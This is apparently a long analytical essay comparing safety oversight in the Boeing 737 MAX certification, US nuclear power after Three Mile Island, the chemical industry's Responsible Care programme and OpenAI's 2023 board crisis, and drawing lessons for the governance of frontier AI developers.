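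An earlier reform had weakened the link between these employees and the FAA. Before it, the FAA appointed individual engineers and dealt with them directly. Under a system introduced in 2005 and fully in place by 2009, Boeing appointed its own representatives, and Boeing managers handled most of their communication with the agency. The change saved the FAA time. But a former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that under the old one, representatives expected to lose their livelihoods if they didn't make the decisions the FAA would have made.

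Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House Committee documented four cases in which representatives knew something important about the MAX, such as the test pilot's slow response, and did not tell the FAA. In most of these cases, no rule required them to do so.

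The MAX had an alert that was supposed to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing learned that the alert did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. A representative accepted a plan to delay the repair until 2020, and Boeing did not tell airlines or the FAA about the defect until after the Lion Air crash.

FAA staff also felt pressure. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the department that certifies aircraft thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Across the FAA's safety organisation, 49% believed the agency would not address safety concerns, though 69% said they were comfortable reporting problems. Only a quarter of the organisation's staff responded, so dissatisfied employees may be overrepresented.

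FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing on at least two matters, the rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787 Dreamliner. Neither caused the crashes, but both show that the FAA's specialists could be overruled even when the agency kept the decision in-house.

### The case for delegation

There is a serious case for delegating certification work to manufacturers. The people who know most about a complicated aircraft are usually those who designed it, and a regulator could not easily hire enough of them. Aviation authorities around the world delegate for this reason, and the FAA had done so for more than 50 years. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while flying more than 10 million flights a year. Company staff did most certification work during that period, and in 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the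 certification activities for their own aircraft.

This record shows that delegation can coexist with very safe flying, but it is weaker evidence of how well the FAA checked new designs. Most airliners in service at any time are older models whose faults engineers have had years to find. Training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed to the record.

The FAA's review of MCAS, which began in January 2019, is better evidence for the defence of delegation. The draft report found that Boeing had complied with the regulations, although the report questioned some assumptions, including those about how quickly pilots would react. FAA engineers applying the same rules might therefore have approved the same aircraft. Boeing employees had also questioned MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and the effects of repeated activation. The expertise was inside the company, as defenders of delegation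 say, but these employees answered to Boeing, and their concerns did not reach the FAA.

A regulator could keep the expertise and repair that connection by requiring company staff to report safety concerns directly to it and protecting those who do. Barkett and colleagues would go further for AI developers, which now judge their own capability thresholds. They want outside evaluators who don't depend on the developers for money or access. But those evaluators would still need a developer's staff to tell them where to look.

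### The months between the crashes

The Lion Air aircraft had nearly crashed the day before the accident. A mechanic had installed a refurbished sensor that gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain's maintenance report did not mention this. The next day a different crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

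Some commentators blamed the airlines or the pilots. Lion Air did have a poor safety record, but both captains who died had more than 5,000 hours on 737s.

On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive on what pilots should do if the stabiliser moved unexpectedly. The agency had named MCAS in a draft but deleted the reference. In December its analysts estimated that if nobody fixed the MCAS software, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years, killing more than 2,900 people, according to the Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). The FAA let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

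The estimate was alarming over the life of the fleet but much less so over a few months. If the risk were spread evenly, there would be one fatal accident for every 14,000 aircraft-years of service. Airlines had roughly 350 MAX aircraft in the three months between the estimate and the second crash, so the probability of a fatal accident in that period would have been about 0.6%. If aircraft stayed in service for 25 years instead of 45, the probability would have been about 1.1%. Officials who trusted these figures could reasonably think they had time to wait for a software update.

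There was little reason to trust the FAA's accident estimates, which depended heavily on how pilots would respond. The FAA concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow its directive and react within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). If 10 crews in 100 failed instead of one, and nothing else changed, the expected number of accidents would rise from about 15 to about 154, and the risk of an accident over three months would rise to between 6% and 11%.

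By then, two crews were known to have faced the fault. One had crashed, and the other had needed help from a third pilot. Neither had seen the FAA's directive, so their flights did not directly test whether its instructions would work. But Boeing's test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator, and the FAA did not know this. The FAA did not begin its own detailed analysis of MCAS until the following month.

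FAA officials repeatedly said they did not have the data to justify grounding the aircraft. Like NASA, the agency allowed flights to continue while safety was uncertain, although a recent crash and an estimate of 15 more crashes gave it good reason to demand proof that the aircraft was safe. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, after another faulty sensor reading had activated MCAS four times, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

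Even after the second crash, the 2018 estimate was not widely understood within the FAA. In December 2019 Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told investigators he was not familiar with the details. A National Academies of Sciences panel later recommended 13 improvements to the FAA's risk assessment method. The FAA refused to discuss the estimate with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

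### How much the rivalry explains

Competition with Airbus explains why Boeing rushed to modify an old aircraft and why it resisted simulator training. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and in 2012 the programme cut 2,000 hours from one kind of electronics testing to save money. But Airbus faced the same competitive pressure and also put new engines on an older aircraft, without a comparable disaster. Airbus had an easier engineering problem because the A320 stands higher off the ground.

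Boeing could also have afforded more safety work. Between 2013 and 2019 it spent $43.1 billion buying back shares, more than four times the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft. By January 2020 it put the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion, almost 50 times the largest discount it might have owed Southwest. Boeing bore much of the financial loss itself, so the hazard externality does not fully explain its choices. A company that understood the danger would have had strong selfish reasons to pay for simulator training.

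Similar failures had already occurred on the 787, an entirely new aircraft that Boeing began developing years before Airbus launched the A320neo. Regulators grounded it in 2013 after two battery failures. US accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had missed the omission. The normalisation of deviance explains less about MCAS than about the shuttle's seals, because the MAX had been in service for only 17 months before the first crash. A more convincing explanation is that competition meant certain answers would cost Boeing money, and its organisation allowed people to avoid asking the questions. The aircraft already carried a second sensor to which Boeing could have connected MCAS.

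### Reform, the door plug and oversight since

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors and no longer activates repeatedly, and pilots train in a simulator. The following month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act still lets the FAA delegate certification work to company employees, but it requires the FAA to approve those employees and prohibits managers from interfering with their work. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates decisions that depend on those assumptions.

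The Act gave Boeing until December 2022 to certify its remaining MAX models without a modern alerting system. Boeing missed the deadline, and Congress waived the requirement in exchange for other safety improvements. One argument for the waiver was that all MAX cockpits should work the same way. Boeing had made a similar argument when it first sought an exception.

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused door opening, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair and put it back without the four bolts needed to hold it in place. In June 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its workers adequately. It also criticised the FAA for not making Boeing correct repeated problems of the same kind. The failure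 occurred in manufacturing, so stricter certification of new designs would not have prevented it.

The FAA responded by limiting MAX production to 38 aircraft a month and putting more inspectors in Boeing's factories. In September 2025, it began letting Boeing issue final safety certificates for some newly built aircraft again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing them in alternate weeks. The FAA had revoked that authority for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In October 2025, it raised the MAX production limit to 42 a month.

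Also in September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations around the time of the door-plug failure. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the company's FAA representatives to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, even though the representative had found that the aircraft did not meet the required standards. The FAA had already renewed Boeing's authority to certify its own work for three years from June 2025.

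## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the main water pumps stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as designed. The valve then stuck open and cooling water escaped through it, while instruments in the control room indicated that the valve was closed.

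The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US nuclear plants, describes the accident in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* (2022). No instrument measured the water level around the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from a gauge elsewhere in the system. That gauge showed plenty of water, and they cut back the emergency cooling. The core overheated, and more than half of it melted. The two million people living nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and studies found no detectable effect on their health.

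The Three Mile Island accident hurt almost nobody, but it changed the study of accidents and the way US utilities run reactors. Most of those utilities were local monopolies with regulated prices. They had little need to compete with each other, and they soon realised that they had strong reason to fear each other's mistakes.

### Perrow's argument and the Berkeley reply

A position paper on Three Mile Island led Charles Perrow to the idea of the normal accident, set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In a later article, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures at the plant. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

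The two conditions for such an accident, complexity and tight coupling, do not always occur together. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another lecturer can replace one who is absent. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand a failure even if they can't stop it. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, which also makes it hard to manage. Fast-moving failures require central control, since only senior staff see the whole plant, but unexpected combinations of small failures require control by the operators closest to the equipment, who are best placed to make sense of them. Perrow doubts that an organisation can be both centralised and decentralised, and concludes that society should abandon, shrink or redesign the systems that could cause a catastrophe.

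Competition plays a limited part in Perrow's argument. In the purest normal accident, nobody is rushing or doing anything seriously wrong. But Perrow adds that production pressure, including pressure from competition, causes more of the small failures that can combine into an accident.

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts were among the Berkeley researchers who responded to Perrow by studying high-reliability organisations. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) described flight operations on aircraft carriers. According to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, the group also studied air traffic control and Pacific Gas and Electric's grid, including its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. All three operations used complex, tightly coupled technology, so Perrow's theory should have applied to them.

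The psychologist Karl Weick and two colleagues later described five habits of high-reliability organisations, which the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018) summarises in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. These organisations study every near miss, and treat a long spell without failures as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough. NASA's managers, by contrast, took comfort from each safe landing, as one would expect from the normalisation of deviance. High-reliability organisations also seek several explanations for an odd event, keep a few people watching the whole operation, and practise improvising. Finally, they address Perrow's dilemma about central control by letting anyone halt work and letting the person with the relevant knowledge decide, while senior managers stay within reach.

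The Berkeley research is a limited guide to whole companies. *Organizing for Reliability*, in which Roberts looks back on the work, notes that the group studied units within larger organisations, such as a carrier's flight deck, and that these were not necessarily typical of the rest. The navy, the air traffic controllers and the local electricity monopoly also had no competitor who would gain customers if they stopped work for a day. Their success therefore can't show whether the same habits would last under competition.

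In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the safety of US nuclear weapons. The case should have favored the Berkeley group's theory, because the armed forces had money, discipline and every reason to be careful. Sagan examined accidents and near misses and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. Training was ineffective, units often failed to learn from accidents, and production pressure and each group's own interests took priority over safety. Sagan later argued that backup systems may do more harm than good. This account of the findings comes from Perrow, who is not neutral, since they support his own theory. The Berkeley group can reply that no US weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion.

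### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Thirty years without a meltdown at 100 reactors would do little to settle the dispute between Perrow's supporters and their opponents. Suppose the supporters expect one meltdown in every 10,000 years of reactor operation, and the opponents expect one in every 100,000. Those reactors would accumulate 3,000 reactor-years, and the probability of no meltdown in that time would be 74% at the higher rate and 97% at the lower one.

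Both theories are also hard to refute. Researchers choose high-reliability organisations for their good safety records, and can stop calling an organisation highly reliable after a disaster. Perrow's supporters can say that any safe organisation has not had its accident yet.

A better test would compare the number of near misses, which are much more common than disasters, at plants that use the same technology but have different habits. If the Berkeley group is right, plants with better habits should have fewer near misses of every kind. If Perrow is right, those plants should have fewer near misses from simple mistakes but about as many from unexpected combinations of failures, and safety devices should often be among the causes. Researchers would have to look for near misses themselves, because a plant that encourages staff to report them will have more on file.

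The two sides disagree less about most real disasters. Perrow accepts that Challenger, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, were not normal accidents, because people made large, avoidable mistakes in each. Even if some accidents are inevitable, better management could prevent many of the worst ones.

### An institute run by the utilities

A presidential commission investigated Three Mile Island and told the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

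Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits this form of self-regulation with a surprising transformation in nuclear safety. Rees reports that officials remembered each utility before the accident as an "island unto itself". The accident made the worst-run plant a threat to every utility, because the public and the government were unlikely to distinguish between a good nuclear company and a bad one. The industry did not expand in the United States for the next three decades.

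In 2010 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks at the plant, and the evaluation included watching crews respond to simulated emergencies. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want managers to focus on ticking boxes. Visiting inspectors could take good ideas back to their own plants, and INPO shared lessons with every plant without naming the site they came from.

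INPO gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% received a 1, and 10% to 15% received a 3 or 4. A 5 meant problems serious enough for a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and revealed every grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At dinner that evening, INPO honored only the plants with a 1, and a former nuclear executive compared that honor to winning an Academy Award.

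Poor grades from INPO were expensive as well as embarrassing. The utilities insured their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they jointly owned. Its staff could see the grades, and it charged lower premiums for better ones. No utility had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and would probably have lost its cover.

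INPO had about 400 employees and a 2010 budget of $99 million, which the utilities paid according to how many reactors they owned. It matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued that INPO had not inspected some plants rigorously enough, and asked whether the industry's money compromised its judgement. INPO also kept its grades from the public, who had to trust the executives to act on them.

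### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in December 1984. In January 1986, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low", according to a chronology by the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert. Pate did not expect improvement until the chairman personally acknowledged the need for it. That June, an NRC report still described Peach Bottom's operators as well qualified, with a positive attitude towards safety. But a month later, the NRC told Congress that the plant was one of the ten most hazardous in the country.

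On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Control-room operators had repeatedly slept on the job, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Nation* (1987), and some had played video games there. Philadelphia Electric wrote a recovery plan, but an industry panel assembled by INPO condemned it. Pate pointed out that most of the managers who had failed for years still held the important positions. The company's president resigned in February 1988 and its chairman retired in April. The NRC let the plant restart a year later.

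Peach Bottom established INPO's reputation, but it also showed how little the institute could do alone. INPO recognised the problem early, but more than two years of its letters and inspections did not fix it. The executives lost their jobs only after the regulator had closed the plant and the shutdown had become expensive. A company spokesman put its cost at $300 million.

The company had a local monopoly, so competition doesn't explain the neglect. But the chronology suggests that it was concentrating on building and starting up another nuclear plant, Limerick, so it still faced production pressure.

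### The safety record and its possible causes

No later accident at a US nuclear power plant has been as serious as Three Mile Island. Over the three decades after INPO's founding, automatic emergency shutdowns also became far less common, and the oil-spill commission reports that collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level.

INPO can't be credited with all of the improvement, because regulation changed at the same time. The NRC required better equipment and operator training, had plants practise for emergencies several times a year, and stationed at least two inspectors at every site. The operators also gained decades of experience with the same reactors. Every nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison. Peach Bottom makes it plausible that INPO helped, but nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened without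 it.

The effect of competition is easier to study because, from the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that competed in wholesale electricity markets. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the sold reactors with the rest, before and after the sales. Safety at the sold reactors did not get worse and may have improved, even though they generated more electricity. Hausman suggests that owners had a strong reason to prevent faults that would stop a reactor, because a running reactor earned so much.

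Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in Hausman's data and methods and found a much smaller improvement in safety. The improvement was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman answered their criticisms in a *Comment* (2019). The dispute is over whether competition helped, and neither analysis found that it did harm.

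These results cover minor failures, not catastrophes, which are too rare to measure. Hausman also warns that the results depend on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant, and that they might not hold for an owner who expects to close a plant soon anyway.

### Responsible Care, a programme without penalties

The chemical industry also tried self-regulation, but with much weaker pressure on its members. The gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal had killed thousands of people, and polls showed the US public blamed chemical companies in general. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade group whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, launched its Responsible Care programme in the United States.

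Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but the programme set no targets for results. A company could technically meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

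King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, measured the results using companies' toxic emissions, weighted by each chemical's toxicity and adjusted for each factory's size and products. Companies that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members. From 1990 to 1996, members also cut their relative emissions more slowly than nonmembers.

That gap was no longer significant when King and Lenox accounted for lasting differences between companies. But this second method can detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the period, so it is a weak test. They found no sign in either analysis that joining made a company improve faster. The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half, and non-members began to improve faster once the programme existed. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention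 to the companies outside it.

Both industries had a shared reputation to protect, so a common threat is evidently not enough to make a safety programme work. A chemical company could protect its reputation by joining its industry's programme and then doing little, because outsiders couldn't see the difference, whereas a nuclear utility that did little would receive a poor grade in front of its peers. However, chemical companies also competed with each other and most utilities did not, so comparing the two programmes can't separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of missing penalties.

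The oil industry's main trade group wrote many of the safety standards for drilling while also lobbying against stricter regulation. Industry officials told the oil-spill commission that those standards had come to reflect what almost every company could already achieve. The commission therefore wanted any new safety institute to be independent of the lobbyists.

### Which conditions hold for AI developers

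There are so few frontier developers that their chief executives could meet more easily than the 26 utility executives did. They also partly share a reputation, since a disaster caused by one company's model could lead to strict laws for all of them. But a smaller failure might send customers to a rival, whereas a household with a badly run electricity company could not switch to another.

INPO probably depended most on the fact that utilities didn't compete for customers. If an inspector from another utility saw a better way to run a plant and took the idea home, the first utility lost nothing. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic would learn much more than safety lessons, and OpenAI could use that knowledge to win customers. Anthropic redacted a report by METR, which doesn't build models, to keep information from competitors. The federal official in charge of offshore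 drilling raised the same objection to an INPO for oil companies. Oil executives also feared that cooperating on safety would expose them to antitrust claims. AI developers could rely on embedded evaluators instead of each other's staff, but they would learn less from their rivals.

The later history of the reactors suggests that some kinds of competition are harmless. A reactor's owner sells electricity at the market price and gains no lasting advantage by generating it a month before anyone else, unlike a developer racing for a lasting lead in AI.

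INPO could also rely on the NRC to close a plant. The US government has some similar power over AI, as it showed when export controls made Claude Mythos 5 unavailable for a time. But export controls are a crude substitute for inspectors at every site and a licence that a regulator can suspend. An insurer could add pressure, as one did for the utilities, but only if developers needed its cover to operate. It would also have to set premiums without a history of AI disasters.

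Inspectors also have to know what good practice is before they can grade anyone. INPO dealt with a small number of known reactor designs at fixed sites. AI models change much faster, and outsiders struggle to apply even the developers' own capability thresholds. The 2026 proposals for an AI standards body would have to settle what counts as good practice and how outsiders can assess it.

### High-reliability research in the study of AI

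AI researchers have mostly borrowed the habits of high-reliability organisations and paid less attention to the outside pressure that INPO put on its members. Dietterich argues that an AI system and the people who use it should together form a high-reliability organisation, in which the AI would, for example, watch for near misses and side effects and pass problems to a human expert when necessary.

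Dietterich also argues that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation can't be highly reliable. In 15 deployments of face recognition, police in South Wales identified 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants but had 2,451 false alarms. Police might be able to handle false alarms at a public event, where staff have time to check each match. An officer confronting someone who may be armed doesn't have that time, so Dietterich opposes using face recognition in US police body cameras.

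Dietterich's last proposal is more doubtful. Under it, an AI system would monitor the people it works with for faults such as overconfidence and complacency, and could halt operations if it found them. Perrow's warning about added safety devices also applies to this monitor.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw on both schools. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) They list six lessons they think AI developers have not learned, including the dangers of constant rushing and of a culture in which nobody wants bad news. From Perrow they take the point that safe components don't guarantee a safe system, so a model that passes its tests may still cause harm once people connect it to other software and rely on it at work.

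Kroll and colleagues' example of rushing is Chernobyl, where operators delayed a safety test until late at night so that nearby factories had power to meet their production quotas. The Soviet Union had no competing electricity companies, so this rush, like NASA's, did not come from a market rival. Kroll and colleagues attribute the rush in AI partly to companies' fear of falling behind competitors, but they support this with general observations about the technology industry rather than evidence from inside frontier developers.

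They are more convincing on why a good safety culture may fail. Letting staff object does little unless the organisation has agreed in advance that certain objections will stop the work. Otherwise managers can reopen the argument each time, when the losses from stopping are immediate. Managers at Thiokol did this on the night before the Challenger launch, and Philadelphia Electric received warnings from INPO for more than two years before the NRC ordered a shutdown.

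## OpenAI's board and its chief executive, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's directors dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. They could do this without a regulator's help, whereas Philadelphia Electric's leaders kept their jobs until a regulator had closed their plant. Within five days the directors had agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four who had voted to dismiss him left the board. Much of the evidence comes from Musk v. OpenAI, a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, filed in 2024 and lost in May 2026.

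### A board with no duty to investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary to raise capital. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission. Most directors were independent, and OpenAI (2023) stated that the independent directors held no shares.

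Investors' profits were capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the non-profit. The non-profit's ordinary stake was reportedly only about 2%, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), a critique by former OpenAI employee Page Hedley and several legal advocates. The non-profit controlled the company despite this small stake, and the investors who funded the company had no vote on who ran it.

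Microsoft and OpenAI depended on each other. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but had no seat on its board. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described investing in OpenAI as a "one-way door", according to GeekWire's report from the trial.

Tasha McCauley, who became a director in 2018, testified that the structure was meant to resist pressure from investors. The structure also required OpenAI's leaders to keep the board informed, and by 2023 McCauley and others doubted that Altman was doing so.

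### Five days in November

The board then had six members. Altman, company president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI, while McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Helen Toner were independent. Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman on a Friday and removed Brockman as chairman. They said in a statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", without giving examples.

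Brockman quit in protest. The board had named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, but she worked to bring Altman back. On 19 November the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, with Anthropic's leaders taking charge. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever recalls that he opposed the idea and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

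Hundreds of employees signed an open letter calling for Altman and Brockman to return, and threatened to follow them to Microsoft, where Nadella had offered both men jobs. Nadella later testified that Microsoft had been ready to take in OpenAI's top executives and much of its staff, The American Bazaar reported.

OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, which would defeat its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but that it was definitely untrue at the time.

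On 21 November, while negotiating his return, Altman texted Microsoft executives about possible directors. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella acknowledged objecting to Greene and another candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Altman then proposed a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo and asked whether the executives could accept it. Those three became the new board, and Altman returned as chief executive without a seat. According to GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’*, Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Even so, Microsoft, an investor with no formal role, had commented on who should supervise the company while the directors with formal power were about to leave.

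### The case against Altman and the outside review

Before the dismissal, Sutskever sent the independent directors a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent it using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions with the directors] disappear". Sutskever had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman.

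Other witnesses supported parts of the complaint. Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley described lies, resistance to oversight and "repeated crisis events". Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She made these criticisms even though she had campaigned for his return.

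The evidence was weaker than the memo's length suggests. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever repeated her accounts of events without checking them with the people involved. Speaking to them "didn't occur to me", he said. In one section, he accused Altman of lying about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed approval from a safety board. Under questioning, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through that review, or whether Altman had supported it.

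The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, and OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. They found that the old board's public statement gave its reasons accurately, and that the board had acted within its broad discretion. They also found that it had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board that month.

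Both sides can find support in these findings, because a decision can be within a board's discretion without being required. WilmerHale did not conclude that the directors were wrong to lose trust in Altman. Taylor and Summers oversaw the review, which was an awkward role because they had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the evidence.

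WilmerHale also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This counts against the popular account that the board was stopping a dangerous model. But trust and safety are hard to separate, because part-time directors learn about safety reviews mainly from managers. If the chief executive misinforms them, they can't tell whether a review took place. The directors' complaint differs from structural secrecy because they believed Altman was deliberately misleading them.

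### Why the power to dismiss was not enough

Employees had stakes in the commercial subsidiary that would be worth little if most of their colleagues left, so each had to guess what the others would do. Suppose a stake is worth 100 if most of the staff stay and nothing if they leave, and another job is worth 20. An employee does better by staying if the chance that most colleagues will stay is above 20%. If a rival offers a job worth 60, that chance has to be above 60%. Microsoft's offer made leaving safer for each employee and so made a mass departure more likely, even among people with no strong feelings about Altman.

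According to a trial report carried by SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed the letter because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many employees trusted Altman. There is little direct evidence of how far money influenced the employees. Sutskever, who supported Altman's reinstatement, denied having worried about his own stake.

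Microsoft's control of computing power made it hard for the board to hold out. Microsoft also had less to lose from OpenAI's collapse than an ordinary investor would. Windows Central's *Satya Nadella believes Sam Altman was fired out of jealousy* recounts that Nadella had once said of Microsoft's position without OpenAI, "We have the data, IP rights, and all the capability."

This also weakens the argument Toner reportedly made. A board whose duty is to humanity should be willing to lose a company that has become dangerous. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, which already had rights to the technology, the work would have continued under directors with ordinary duties to shareholders. Dismissing Altman could have ended the non-profit's control over the technology without slowing its development.

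Competition for researchers gave OpenAI's employees somewhere else to go, which made it harder for the board to enforce its decision. This effect of competition differs from the race in the economic models. Nobody has shown that fear of a rival caused the dispute between Altman and the board.

### Whether a better-prepared board could have won

A simpler explanation is that the directors had enough power and used it badly. Sutskever testified that the process "was rushed" because the board was inexperienced. The directors did not warn important stakeholders, and they chose an interim chief executive who did not support their decision. They risked losing a second interim chief executive, Shear, when he asked for evidence. Nadella said he never received a specific explanation and called the board's handling of the matter "amateur city".

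Nadella's verdict is not neutral, because he had a commercial reason to want Altman back, but the criticism doesn't depend on him. The directors could have interviewed the people named in Sutskever's memo, hired outside lawyers before the dismissal instead of after it, and prepared a public account with examples. Some employees might then have waited. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way, which suggests that the board hadn't seriously planned for a revolt.

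The directors did have a reason for secrecy, though. If Altman had heard of the plan, he could have rallied the staff and Microsoft before the vote, and consulting more people would have made a leak more likely. Better preparation also would not have changed the employees' stakes, Microsoft's computers or its job offers. The most plausible reading combines the two explanations. The directors did not legally need proof, but in practice they had to persuade hundreds of employees and a major investor within days. A board in that position needs unusually strong evidence, and much of this board's evidence was secondhand.

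The attempt to remove Altman may have weakened the safeguards it relied on. A paper described in Fortune (2026) argues that OpenAI's guardians hurt investors and undermined their own mission, since Altman stayed while the safety-minded directors and several leading researchers left. Campbell testified that the replacement directors lacked comparable safety experience, and by the end of 2024 OpenAI had dissolved two teams working on long-term risks. These changes might have happened anyway as the company grew more commercial, so they can't be attributed entirely to the dismissal.

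### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its non-profit's control of the commercial company and leave the non-profit to fund charitable work in fields such as health and education. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court. After they intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the non-profit in control. It completed the revised restructuring on 28 October 2025.

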